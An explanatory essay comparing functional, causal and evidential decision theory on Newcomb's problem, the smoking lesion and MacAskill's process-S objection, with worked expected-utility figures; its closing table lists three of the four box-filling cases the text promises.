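# Functional decision theory in Newcomb-style problems: do its verdicts depend on agency or on subjunctive dependence?

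## What are the problems and the theories in dispute?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of what it is rational for a person to do, given what she believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The three theories agree in everyday choices but disagree when an act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause. Philosophers have long compared CDT and EDT on two imaginary cases of this kind, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. Under FDT, one should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that looked inconsistent to earlier writers. William MacAskill objected in 2019 that this combination rests on an arbitrary distinction between predictions that agents make and regularities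 with no agent behind them.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that bears his name, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a decider faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already guessed her choice, put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it guessed she would one-box, and left. Dollars stand for utility, the measure of how much the decider values an outcome, so each extra dollar counts for as much as the last.

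Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states some conditions that most writers leave implicit. No influence runs backwards in time. The decider has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and she may change her mind. The predictor must also be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately. If 99% of people took both boxes, a predictor who always guessed "both" would be right 99% of the time without any skill, and nobody's choice would give any information about what is in the opaque box.

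All three theories tell the decider to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability on the supposition that she does the act:

Expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o*, supposing *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an act, *o* ranges over the outcomes, U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, and Σ means "add these up". A ticket that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of $50. Yudkowsky and Soares present the three theories as different readings of "supposing", which disagree about what else the decider should imagine changing when she imagines doing *a*.

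On EDT, she should imagine learning that she did it. An act is as good as the outcomes that one should expect on getting that piece of news, so the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities:

Expected utility under EDT = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given *a*. News of one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full, and news of two-boxing makes it 1% likely.

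- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure in their discussion of EDT, but give the correct $990,000 when they do the same calculation for FDT.) The predictor could be much less accurate, because with these payoffs one-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT at any accuracy above 50.05%. This is why Neal thinks a laboratory could in principle stage a real Newcomb problem with a mediocre predictor.

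On CDT, an act is as good as what it would cause. The formula looks almost the same:

Expected utility under CDT = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which sets the variable for the act by hand in a model of the situation and recomputes only what depends on it. For CDT, that means only what the act causally affects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses smoking to explain the difference between the evidential and causal quantities. The evidential quantity compares people who smoke with people who don't, while the causal quantity compares how things would go if everyone smoked with how they would go if no one did. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* sets out an earlier formula by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which takes its weights from the probabilities of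 conditionals of the form "if I did *a*, then *S* would be the case". Both versions of CDT give the same result in Newcomb's problem.

The decider's choice does not cause the opaque box to be full or empty. Call the probability that it is full *p*. Since an intervention on the act leaves *p* alone, the same *p* appears in both sums:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

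Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she does not need to know *p*. But the predictor can follow this argument too, so people who accept it will nearly always find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, while one-boxers leave with a million.

### The smoking lesion problem

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms (1980), counts against EDT, even though EDT looks like the better way to get what one wants in Newcomb's problem. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless and is correlated with a fatal lung cancer only because an arterial lesion causes both. People with the lesion love to smoke, and 99% of them develop the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. A woman deciding whether to smoke can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

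A follower of CDT smokes, because smoking affects neither the lesion nor the cancer. If she thinks it 50% likely that she has the lesion, her chance of cancer is 50% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000. The $1,000 difference is the same for any other starting probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 99% is the chance of cancer given the lesion. Applying EDT also requires the chance of the lesion given that she smokes and given that she refrains, which they do not supply. If these are 80% and 20%, for illustration, her chance of cancer is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 given that she smokes, and 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206 given that she refrains.

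- Smoking: $1,000 + 0.206 × $1,000,000 = $207,000
- Refraining: 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000

So a follower of EDT refrains. Because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000, they would refrain even if the two lesion rates differed by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Most philosophers find this advice bad. Someone who follows it gives up a pleasure to avoid evidence of a condition she already has or lacks. Sjölander describes the smoking lesion problem as "relatively uncontroversial" and Newcomb's problem as far more disputed. Some evidential decision theorists deny that EDT gives this advice. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", for instance, lets a follower of EDT smoke because her felt urge to smoke already gives her any evidence the act could provide. The figures above use the standard form of EDT.

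### Why one-boxing and smoking seemed incompatible

Yudkowsky and Soares chose their payoffs so that the two problems match exactly. One table serves for both:

| | Opaque box full, or no cancer | Opaque box empty, or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes, or smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box, or refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Gibbard and Harper, whose *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) is one of the founding papers of CDT, argued that a rational person cannot both one-box and smoke. As Yudkowsky and Soares report the argument, a background process in each case settles whether the decider gets the $1,000,000, and nothing she does now can affect that process. She can only take or leave a sure $1,000. If the statistical link between her act and the $1,000,000 is a good reason to leave the $1,000 in the box, it is an equally good reason not to smoke. If she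 may ignore the link when deciding whether to smoke, because she cannot change the past, she may also ignore it when deciding whether to take the second box. The two consistent positions are therefore to one-box and refrain from smoking, as EDT recommends, or to two-box and smoke, as CDT recommends. Causal decision theorists then argue that since refraining is plainly irrational, one-boxing must be irrational too.

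The argument works only if the two background processes are alike in every way that bears on the choice. Yudkowsky had given a reason to doubt this in 2010. In his thought experiment, a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments, one to take only one box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one to refrain from smoking, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will accept the first and reject the second, so even by the standards of CDT, a predictor differs from a lesion. But the thought experiment establishes less than Yudkowsky wanted. An early commitment can *cause* a favourable prediction, and a causal decision theorist can admit that while still taking both boxes once the predictor has gone. To defend one-boxing at that stage, Yudkowsky and Soares need a link between choice and prediction that is neither causal nor merely statistical.

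FDT is their attempt to supply one. A person's reasoning computes a decision function, which maps their beliefs, aims and situation to a choice. According to FDT, they should choose the output of this function that would have the best results, taking into account every place where that output matters. The output matters both in the decider's own head and in the predictor's model of the decider, but it doesn't affect who has the lesion.

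| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Refrain |
| CDT | Two boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | One box | Smoke |

Kocurek gives the same six verdicts in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, though he is a causal decision theorist and thinks CDT gets both cases right. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs something like the decider's own algorithm. If the predictor merely checks for some trait that one-boxers tend to share, FDT recommends taking both boxes.

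### The participants

For its first four decades, the argument was mostly between evidential and causal decision theorists in philosophy journals. FDT developed outside those journals, in Yudkowsky's work and on the forum LessWrong, and academic philosophers have mostly been unimpressed. Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, published a critique in 2018. MacAskill followed with *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an informal note that he apologised was sloppier than a philosophy paper should be, and it has shaped much of the discussion since. Levinstein and Soares argued for FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

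The dispute revived in 2026. Bentham's Bulldog restated the case against FDT at length. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* answered with a reduced version, pragmatic FDT, whose followers depart from CDT only where they can find, check and benefit from a match between their own decision process and another. Neal defended CDT in August, fifty-seven years after Nozick's article, and began by admitting that the debate had produced no consensus. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the two camps as at an impasse.

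One of MacAskill's objections bears directly on the two problems above. Suppose that some lesion-like physical process, which he calls S, tends to cause both one-boxing and money in the opaque box. He thinks a follower of FDT would two-box if S acted on the box directly, but one-box if another agent inspected S and filled the box accordingly, and he asks why involving an agent should make such a difference. Defenders of FDT answer that the agent makes no difference in itself. They appeal instead to subjunctive dependence, the relation in which two systems' behaviour depends on the same function because both compute it, and a pocket calculator can stand in that relation as well as a person can. Their answer concerns the predictor, and it has to hold in cases where S, the agent and the computation vary independently. Agency might also matter in the decider. FDT is advice to someone who can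 ask what would follow if her own decision function had a different output, and Kocurek doubts that most human beings know which function that is.

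## What is subjunctive dependence, and how does it produce a verdict?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their account of Newcomb's problem on subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. A function here is a mathematical rule that assigns an output to every input, and many different machines or brains can compute it. For example, suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are each working out 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows 7336 too. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether abstract objects such as functions really exist. They could have said that the calculators depend on each other, and they mention the function only to simplify the exposition.

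The match need not be perfect. A cosmic ray might change a digit on one of the calculators, but its display would still be good evidence about the other. Similarly, errors in a predictor's model of the decider weaken the dependence without removing it, so the theory also applies to a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

Subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, so Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine finding a second calculator on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. Its answers would match ours without any shared event to explain the match. Newcomb's predictor has presumably studied the decider, so there is causation in the background, but none of it starts from the choice the decider is about to make, and CDT counts only what that choice causes.

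### What counts as dependence

Suppose a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays. If it displayed a different number, she would write a different number, so what she writes depends causally on the calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it also depends subjunctively on the calculator, because they treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

Statistical correlation is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is a calculator in Tokyo. Had the scribe chosen a green one for Paris, that would have made no difference to the colour of the calculator in Tokyo.

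The scribe fits the official definition rather badly, because she copies rather than adds and could do her job without knowing any arithmetic. But like a second calculator, she would have produced a different output if the sum had come out differently. Subjunctive dependence therefore has a narrow sense, in which two systems compute the same function, and a broad sense, in which something would have been different if a function's output had been different. FDT needs the broad sense even in Newcomb's problem, because the money in the opaque box computes nothing. The predictor put it there, so the decider's function can make a difference to it only if the chain of dependence may include ordinary causal steps.

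Levinstein and Soares moved from the narrow notion towards the broad one as they revised *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In the old story behind the title, Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow, having already predicted which city the man will be in. In the 2017 conference version, Death runs a copy or near copy of the man's decision procedure, and Levinstein and Soares say that good predictors in general use the same procedure as the person they predict, or a similar one. In the later manuscript, Death may know nothing about how the man thinks and just look him up in an appointment book that reliably lists where people will be. Levinstein and Soares argue that the entry still depends on the man's decision function, since it reads "Damascus" because the function's output is "stay". The published abstract mentions only multiple implementations of one function, which is a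 narrower relation than the one in the manuscript.

It also has a limit, which the 2017 version did not discuss. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and a predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this should take both boxes, because the prediction would have been the same whatever her function's output. So a predictor can have a good record without its predictions depending on the decider's function. This seems to conflict with another remark in the same manuscript, that the predictions of reliably good predictors depend "somehow or other" on that function. The two claims are consistent only if a "reliable" predictor is one who would have been right whichever way the decider had chosen. Neal makes a related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume a predictor who models the individual decider, whereas the predictor in his own realistic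 version of Newcomb's problem sorts people into categories.

A LessWrong post, *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, offers a different test, which is to imagine choosing the decider's source code and see which correlations between her decision and the prediction survive. If the prediction is based on her blue eyes, new code could change her decision without changing the prediction, so the correlation could break, whereas a predictor who reads the code would change the prediction to match. A commenter who summarised the post liked the idea but called it imperfect, because FDT should apply to humans too.

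### One act or every instance of it

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy with CDT, replacing causal dependence with subjunctive dependence. A follower of either theory compares her options by imagining a change and keeping fixed everything that doesn't depend on it. The theories differ in whether she imagines changing a type or a token, in Charles Sanders Peirce's sense. The word "the" is one type, and each printed "the" on a page is a token of it. A follower of CDT imagines changing a token, her own physical act on this occasion, while a follower of FDT imagines changing the type, and every token changes with it.

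Yudkowsky and Soares think that changing the token alone makes little sense when other things depend on the same function. They compare it to imagining that a sound calculator working on 6288 + 1048 displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336. A causal decision theorist could reply that it is at least as odd to suppose, as FDT requires, that a function gives an output it does not give.

The choice between type and token matters most clearly in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A decider and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The decider's payoffs are as follows, and the twin's are the same with the roles reversed.

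| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Decider cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Decider defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT reasons that her act has no effect on her twin. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

A follower of FDT reasons that she and her twin are going through the same train of thought, which must lead them both to the same choice. She therefore considers only the outcomes in which their choices match. She gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so she cooperates, purely for her own gain. A follower of EDT also cooperates, but she does so because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin cooperates.

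The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and the payoffs here match those in the table for that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use the similarity to explain why a follower of FDT takes one box. The predictor may think differently from the decider, but her accurate model of the decider is in effect the decider's twin.

Subjunctive dependence can hold among more than two people. Suppose ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to get to a voting booth, and a voter receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If everyone knows that the whole group follows CDT, nobody votes unless they are already convinced that the others will. Followers of FDT vote because each expects the other nine to reason as she does.

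### The equation

Yudkowsky and Soares state CDT and FDT in nearly identical form.

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

The symbols mean the following.

- *a* is one of the available acts, and Act is the variable for what the decider physically does.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome. E(*V* | …) is its expected value, the same probability-weighted sum as in the earlier formulas.
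- *x* is what she has observed, and Obs is the variable for her observations.
- *P* is her set of probabilities.
- *G* is a graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it. CDT's graph has only causal arrows. FDT's graph has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well.
- do(…) is Pearl's intervention, whose effects follow the arrows of *G*.
- "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)", in quotation marks, is the name of a variable in the decider's own model. It stands for whatever her decision function outputs when it receives these probabilities, this graph and these observations.

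The last item looks circular, because the decider's model must contain a variable whose name refers to that model. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can name the output before she knows what it is, just as someone can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

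The intervention in CDT's equation sets the variable for a bodily movement, whereas the one in FDT's sets the variable for the result of a computation, and the movement is one consequence of that result. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes FDT's approach as putting the decider's own decision process into her model of the world, where other variables can depend on it.

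The two theories also differ in how they handle evidence. A follower of CDT conditions on her observation *x*, ruling out every possibility that conflicts with it, and then compares her acts. In FDT's equation, only the intervention is to the right of the conditioning bar. The observation is only an input to the function, so a new observation changes which variable a follower of FDT sets. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in one box if and only if she predicted that the decider, on seeing it there, would leave behind the $1,000 in the other.

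Suppose that the decider sees the million. A follower of CDT takes that as settled, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both boxes. A follower of FDT sets the output of her function for the input "full" and lets everything that depends on this output vary, including whether the box is full. If the output is "take both", the predictor has probably foreseen it, and the decider is probably looking at an empty box. Assume that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the decider would take both boxes on seeing the million missing. The figures are then $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it, so she leaves $1,000 that she can see and could safely pick up. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the most common view is that she should take both. (In the version of FDT that they prefer, the decider chooses a whole policy, a rule that pairs each possible observation with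 an act. They think that this changes the advice only in some problems with several deciders.)

### The graphs for the two problems

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, with no observation to complicate matters, a follower of CDT can use a graph with these two chains:

- predisposition → act → payoff
- predisposition → prediction → opaque box → payoff

Her predisposition is a common cause of her act and the prediction. She intervenes on the act, which lies below the fork, so nothing in the second chain moves. A follower of FDT uses a graph of the same shape but replaces the predisposition with the output of her decision function:

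- function's output → act → payoff
- function's output → prediction → opaque box → payoff

Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent intervene on the output at the top of the graph. Setting the output to "one box" makes it certain that she takes one box and 99% likely that the opaque box is full. Setting it to "both" makes it certain that she takes both and 1% likely that the opaque box is full. The expected utilities are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. These match EDT's, but they come from an intervention on the graph.

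One objection to this reasoning is that once the decider has worked out that she will take one box, she can be 99% sure that the opaque box is full, so she should change her mind and take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that changing her mind would require her function to have a different output. When she imagines that, she must also imagine a different prediction and a box that is probably empty. She doesn't imagine her act changing while the computation behind it stays the same, and she can reason this way without believing that any signal travels back in time to the predictor.

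For the smoking lesion problem, a follower of CDT can reuse the Newcomb graph with the variables renamed. A follower of FDT needs a different graph, with an arrow from her function's output to the act but none to the cancer, because whether she develops cancer does not depend on that output. In the simple version of the reasoning, her chance of cancer is the same *p* whether she smokes or refrains, so smoking gains her $1,000.

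The formal version is more complicated. The lesion is supposed to influence whether people smoke, but the model can't represent this with an arrow from the lesion to the output of the decision function. As Levinstein and Soares explain in discussing another lesion case, a function's output follows from its inputs, so a lesion cannot change what a fixed function gives for fixed inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares instead let the lesion determine the decider's preferences. With the lesion, she values smoking at $1,000. Without it, she values smoking at minus $1. Each set of preferences has its own decision function, and the lesion determines which function controls her act. She cannot tell which one she is running.

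Let *p* be the chance that she has the lesion, and suppose she is running the function that goes with liking to smoke. Setting its output to "smoke" leaves *p* unchanged and affects what she does only if she has the lesion. The expected gain from smoking is therefore *p* × $1,000. If *p* is 50% and she would refrain without the lesion, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000. Under CDT the difference is the full $1,000, so smoking is again the better choice.

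Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike this model, because it requires someone to make a choice without knowing what she wants. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. This is a significant concession, since the problem supplies half of the contrast that MacAskill attacks, but it does not undo the basic reasoning. Both versions get their verdict from the missing arrow between the function's output and the cancer.

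### Where the graph comes from

The calculations in these examples are easy once the dependence graph is given. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred something more basic than a graph, an operator that takes any logical or mathematical statement and works out how the world would look if it were true, but they could not see how to define one. They therefore make the graph an input to the theory, and they call working out such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is sympathetic to FDT but also grants that the theory may be under-defined.

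Their defence is that CDT has to be given a graph as well. This is correct about the form of the two theories, since neither equation produces an answer until someone supplies *G*, and CDT itself doesn't specify what causes what. Soares and Benja Fallenstein had argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that even CDT's graph is a more questionable assumption than it looks. It has to represent the decider's act as a single indivisible node, and they found it unclear whether such a graph lets CDT identify the best act.

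But the parallel is much weaker for finding the right graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observations and experiments. To test whether smoking causes cancer, a researcher could, ethics aside, assign some people to smoke and compare them with the rest. Nobody can change the sum of 6288 + 1048 to see which calculators' outputs change with it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their equation rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, that no comparable method exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and that Pearl's framework may be unable to provide one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) characterises and distinguishes the main decision theories using a richer kind of graph, with extra variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary ones. A shared notation makes the theories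 easier to compare, but a decider who uses it still has to know which arrows to draw.

Levinstein and Soares say that the right dependencies are clear in all the problems they discuss, and that a decider can partly infer them from her probabilities. The eye-colour predictor shows how this might work. Once we know someone's eye colour, her choice gives us no further information about the prediction, which suggests that the prediction doesn't depend on the choice. But probabilities alone don't determine the dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same probability distribution, relabelled, to describe a follower of EDT in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, but a follower of FDT needs a different graph for each.

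A decider who is unsure of the graph can still use the theory. Levinstein and Soares give a general formula that averages an act's expected utility across the possible graphs, weighting each graph by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she gives probability *g* to the usual Newcomb graph and the rest to a graph like the eye-colour one, where the prediction doesn't depend on her function. One-boxing's expected payoff is $979,000 higher than two-boxing's on the first graph and $1,000 lower on the second, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility overall whenever *g* is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%.

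So with these payoffs, even a small probability of dependence is enough to justify one-boxing. The same averaging makes FDT's other famous verdict, that a smoker should keep smoking, harder to justify. If she gave a probability of 0.2% to a graph on which her cancer depended on her decision function as closely as a good prediction does, then by the same calculation she should refrain. To justify smoking, she has to be almost certain that her cancer does not depend on her decision function.

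## Does it matter whether an agent makes the prediction?

A follower of FDT ignores a lesion when she decides but takes a predictor into account, which is justified only if the two really differ. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that the difference is sharp and offers two cases involving process S in support.

### Process S

In the first case, S tends to cause both one-boxing and money in the opaque box. It acts on the box directly, without anyone making a prediction. One-boxers usually find the million, but only because most of them have S. MacAskill calls this a "mere statistical regularity" and says that FDT will recommend two-boxing. Defenders of FDT agree. The case is the smoking lesion problem with money in place of health, and the chance of a full box is the same whatever the decider's function outputs.

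MacAskill then supposes that S affects the box through an observer instead of directly. The observer looks at S and puts the money in if he sees that S will cause the decider to one-box. MacAskill writes that a defender of FDT will now "presumably" want to recommend one-boxing, "because there's an agent making predictions".

He objects that the change is too small to reverse the advice. In both versions, S is the source of the correlation, the decider has no influence over S, and the opaque box is already full or empty when she chooses. The payoffs are the same, and so are the odds if the observer is reliable. The only difference is that S now affects the box through a person. It is hard to see why the decider should care whether S opens a valve directly or a man opens it whenever a light indicates that S is present.

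He adds some intermediate cases, in which the observer is too unsophisticated to understand what he is doing, or understands it only partly. At some level of sophistication, MacAskill says, the observer stops being "a conduit for a causal process" and starts "instantiating the right sort of algorithm", and FDT's advice suddenly changes. (A companion argument, in which S itself gradually becomes more like an agent, raises the same worry about a sudden jump.)

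But a predictor's sophistication doesn't determine whether it runs the decider's algorithm. A brilliant observer who fills the box whenever he finds S doesn't need to run her algorithm, and even a machine that understands nothing can run it. MacAskill writes as though an observer who understood enough would thereby be running the algorithm, so his cases vary both how sophisticated the predictor is and whether it runs the algorithm.

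### Why the objection looked fair

Yudkowsky and Soares's own wording gives MacAskill some excuse. They say the two standard problems differ because the predictor builds an accurate model of the decider and reasons about her behaviour, while the carcinogenic lesion doesn't. The cancer, they write, "is not evaluating the agent's future decisions". They introduce subjunctive dependence as the respect in which "predictor-like things" depend on what someone will do and "lesion-like things" do not. When they explain where the three theories differ, their example is a situation in which another actor makes predictions. Reasoning and evaluating are things that minds do, so someone who read only these passages could easily conclude that FDT has one rule for minds and another for everything else.

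Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence requires two physical systems to compute the same function, but neither has to be an agent. Their standard example is a pair of calculators, neither of which evaluates anyone. They allow the predictor's representation of the decider to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. They criticize CDT's followers for ignoring correlations with "environmental processes that implement the same decision procedure", a phrase that covers a twin, a computer or anything else that does the computation. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, as published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doesn't require an implementation of the function to be an agent either.

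The pink calculators are the clearest evidence against the agency reading. If both are working on the same sum, their displays are dependent but their colours are independent, and no classification of whole objects as predictor-like or lesion-like could capture that. The test has to be whether a particular feature, such as the number on a calculator's display or the money a predictor puts in a box, would have been different if a particular function had given a different output.

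Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can't show whether functional decision theory's verdicts depend on agency or on an accurate model of the decider's function, because Newcomb's predictor has both and the lesion has neither. MacAskill was right to look for a case with one but not the other.

### Heighn's reply

The most direct answer to MacAskill is Heighn's *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the opening post of a short debate on LessWrong. Heighn is a pseudonymous defender of FDT, and omnizoid is the name Bentham's Bulldog uses there. Heighn says that MacAskill has the criterion wrong, because subjunctive dependence is what matters for FDT, and there is none between S and the decider. The observer who inspects S doesn't compute the decider's function, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes whether he is there or not.

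If this is right, the observer makes no difference to FDT's advice, so MacAskill's question about why the observer should make such a difference has a false premise.

The graph for the case supports Heighn. A follower of FDT who knows that the observer looks only at S should draw three chains:

- S → inclination to one-box → act → payoff
- S → observer → opaque box → payoff
- function's output → act → payoff

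Like the lesion, S has to work through something like her preferences. When she sets her function's output by hand and follows the arrows, she reaches her act and then her payoff, but never the observer or the box. Removing the observer shortens the second chain by one step, but there is still no path from her function's output to the money in the box.

Suppose instead that S did depend on the output of her decision function. The contents of the box would then depend on that output through S, and FDT would recommend one-boxing with or without an observer. So whether or not S depends on the output, adding an observer who merely passes on the state of S doesn't change FDT's advice.

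### What the observer sees in S

omnizoid was not persuaded. He argued that the observer's report depends on whether the person will actually one-box because of the lesion, so there is subjunctive dependence after all, and FDT makes the right choice turn on the exact mechanism that fills the box. Heighn replied that this is "just a correlation". The observer makes his prediction by looking at S, and MacAskill stipulated that S produces a mere statistical regularity and is not a predictor. omnizoid then described the observer as looking at the decider's brain and acting only if that brain is likely to output one-boxing. Heighn answered that he looks at the lesion, not the brain.

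MacAskill's text offers support for both of them. He says that S *tends* to cause one-boxing, which suggests a statistical link across many people. But he also says that an observer who sees that S *will* cause this particular decider to one-box puts the money in, which suggests knowledge about her. These are different observers, and we can tell them apart by keeping S fixed and changing the decision.

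Suppose that S is present and the decider's function outputs "both". An observer who relies on statistics fills the box anyway, like a doctor who leaves coriander out of a patient's lunch without asking her, because people with a gene she carries usually dislike it. The observer needs a test for S and a record of how people with S have behaved, but he doesn't need to know how this decider thinks. An observer who sees what S will cause in this decider leaves the box empty, because S will not cause her to one-box. He must know how she will respond to S, which depends partly on her decision function, so in practice he would have to model her.

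Applying the statistics to a follower of FDT raises a further problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the smoking lesion problem is unfair to EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The decider must therefore unknowingly belong to a population that mostly decides in some other way. Likewise, if everybody followed FDT and knew how S and the box were connected, they would all take both boxes, and S would not be correlated with one-boxing. The correlation has to come from people who decide differently or don't know about S. So an observer who fills the box for a follower of FDT because she has S is relying on a pattern that doesn't hold for people like her, and he may be wrong about her even if his overall record is excellent.

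Later in the exchange, Heighn granted a conditional version of omnizoid's point. If an observer can infer the decider's whole decision procedure from whether S is present, and then carries out that procedure himself, there is subjunctive dependence. The problem is then equivalent to Newcomb's problem, and FDT recommends one-boxing. Heighn called the assumption "pretty absurd" and doubted that MacAskill had it in mind.

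This is a lot to assume, but S might be a stretch of genetic code that fixes every step of a person's reasoning about boxes. The observer sequences the code and works through the steps on paper to their result. His notes then contain what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "twin" of the decider. Both parts of the assumption are necessary. If he learned from S which function she was running but never worked out its output, he would have no basis for a prediction. And once he can compute her function, S is just one way of finding out which function to compute. He could learn that equally well from a long interview.

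The concession weakens FDT very little. The advice changes between the observer who only checks for S and the observer who computes the decider's function, but both are agents, so agency can't explain the change. But omnizoid is right that the mechanism that fills the box matters on FDT, and two mechanisms with the same record of success can require opposite choices.

### Four ways to fill the box

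Four cases with the same odds show this more exactly. In each, the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Half of past players took only the opaque box and half took both. The opaque box was full for 99% of the one-boxers and 1% of the two-boxers. In the two cases that involve S, half of the players have S, and the opaque box is full exactly when S is present. Of the players with S, 99% one-box, compared with 1% of those without it.

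If S directly trips a switch that drops the money into the box, a follower of FDT takes both boxes. Her chance of having S is 50% whether she sets her function's output to "one box" or "both". One-boxing is therefore worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

**An agent reads only S.** A clerk tests each player for S and puts in the money if the test is positive. He wants to reward one-boxers and knows that people with S tend to one-box, so he is making a prediction in the ordinary sense. But he would have done the same whatever the decider's function had output. Her expected payoffs are again $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, so she takes both boxes.

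**An agent models the decider.** A psychologist studies the decider, reasons through the problem as the decider would, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if this reasoning leads to one-boxing. The psychologist is wrong 1% of the time. This is the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Under functional decision theory, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the decider takes one box.

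A computer runs a copy of the decider's decision function on a description of the two boxes. It releases the $1 million if the output is "one box", except that a fault reverses the result 1% of the time. The machine has no aims and no beliefs about her, and nobody is watching it. Under functional decision theory, her expected payoff is $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both, so she takes one.

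| What fills the box | Is it an agent? | Does the money depend on her function? | One-boxing | Two-boxing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S directly | No | No | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| A clerk who tests for S | Yes | No | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| A psychologist who models her | Yes | Yes | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
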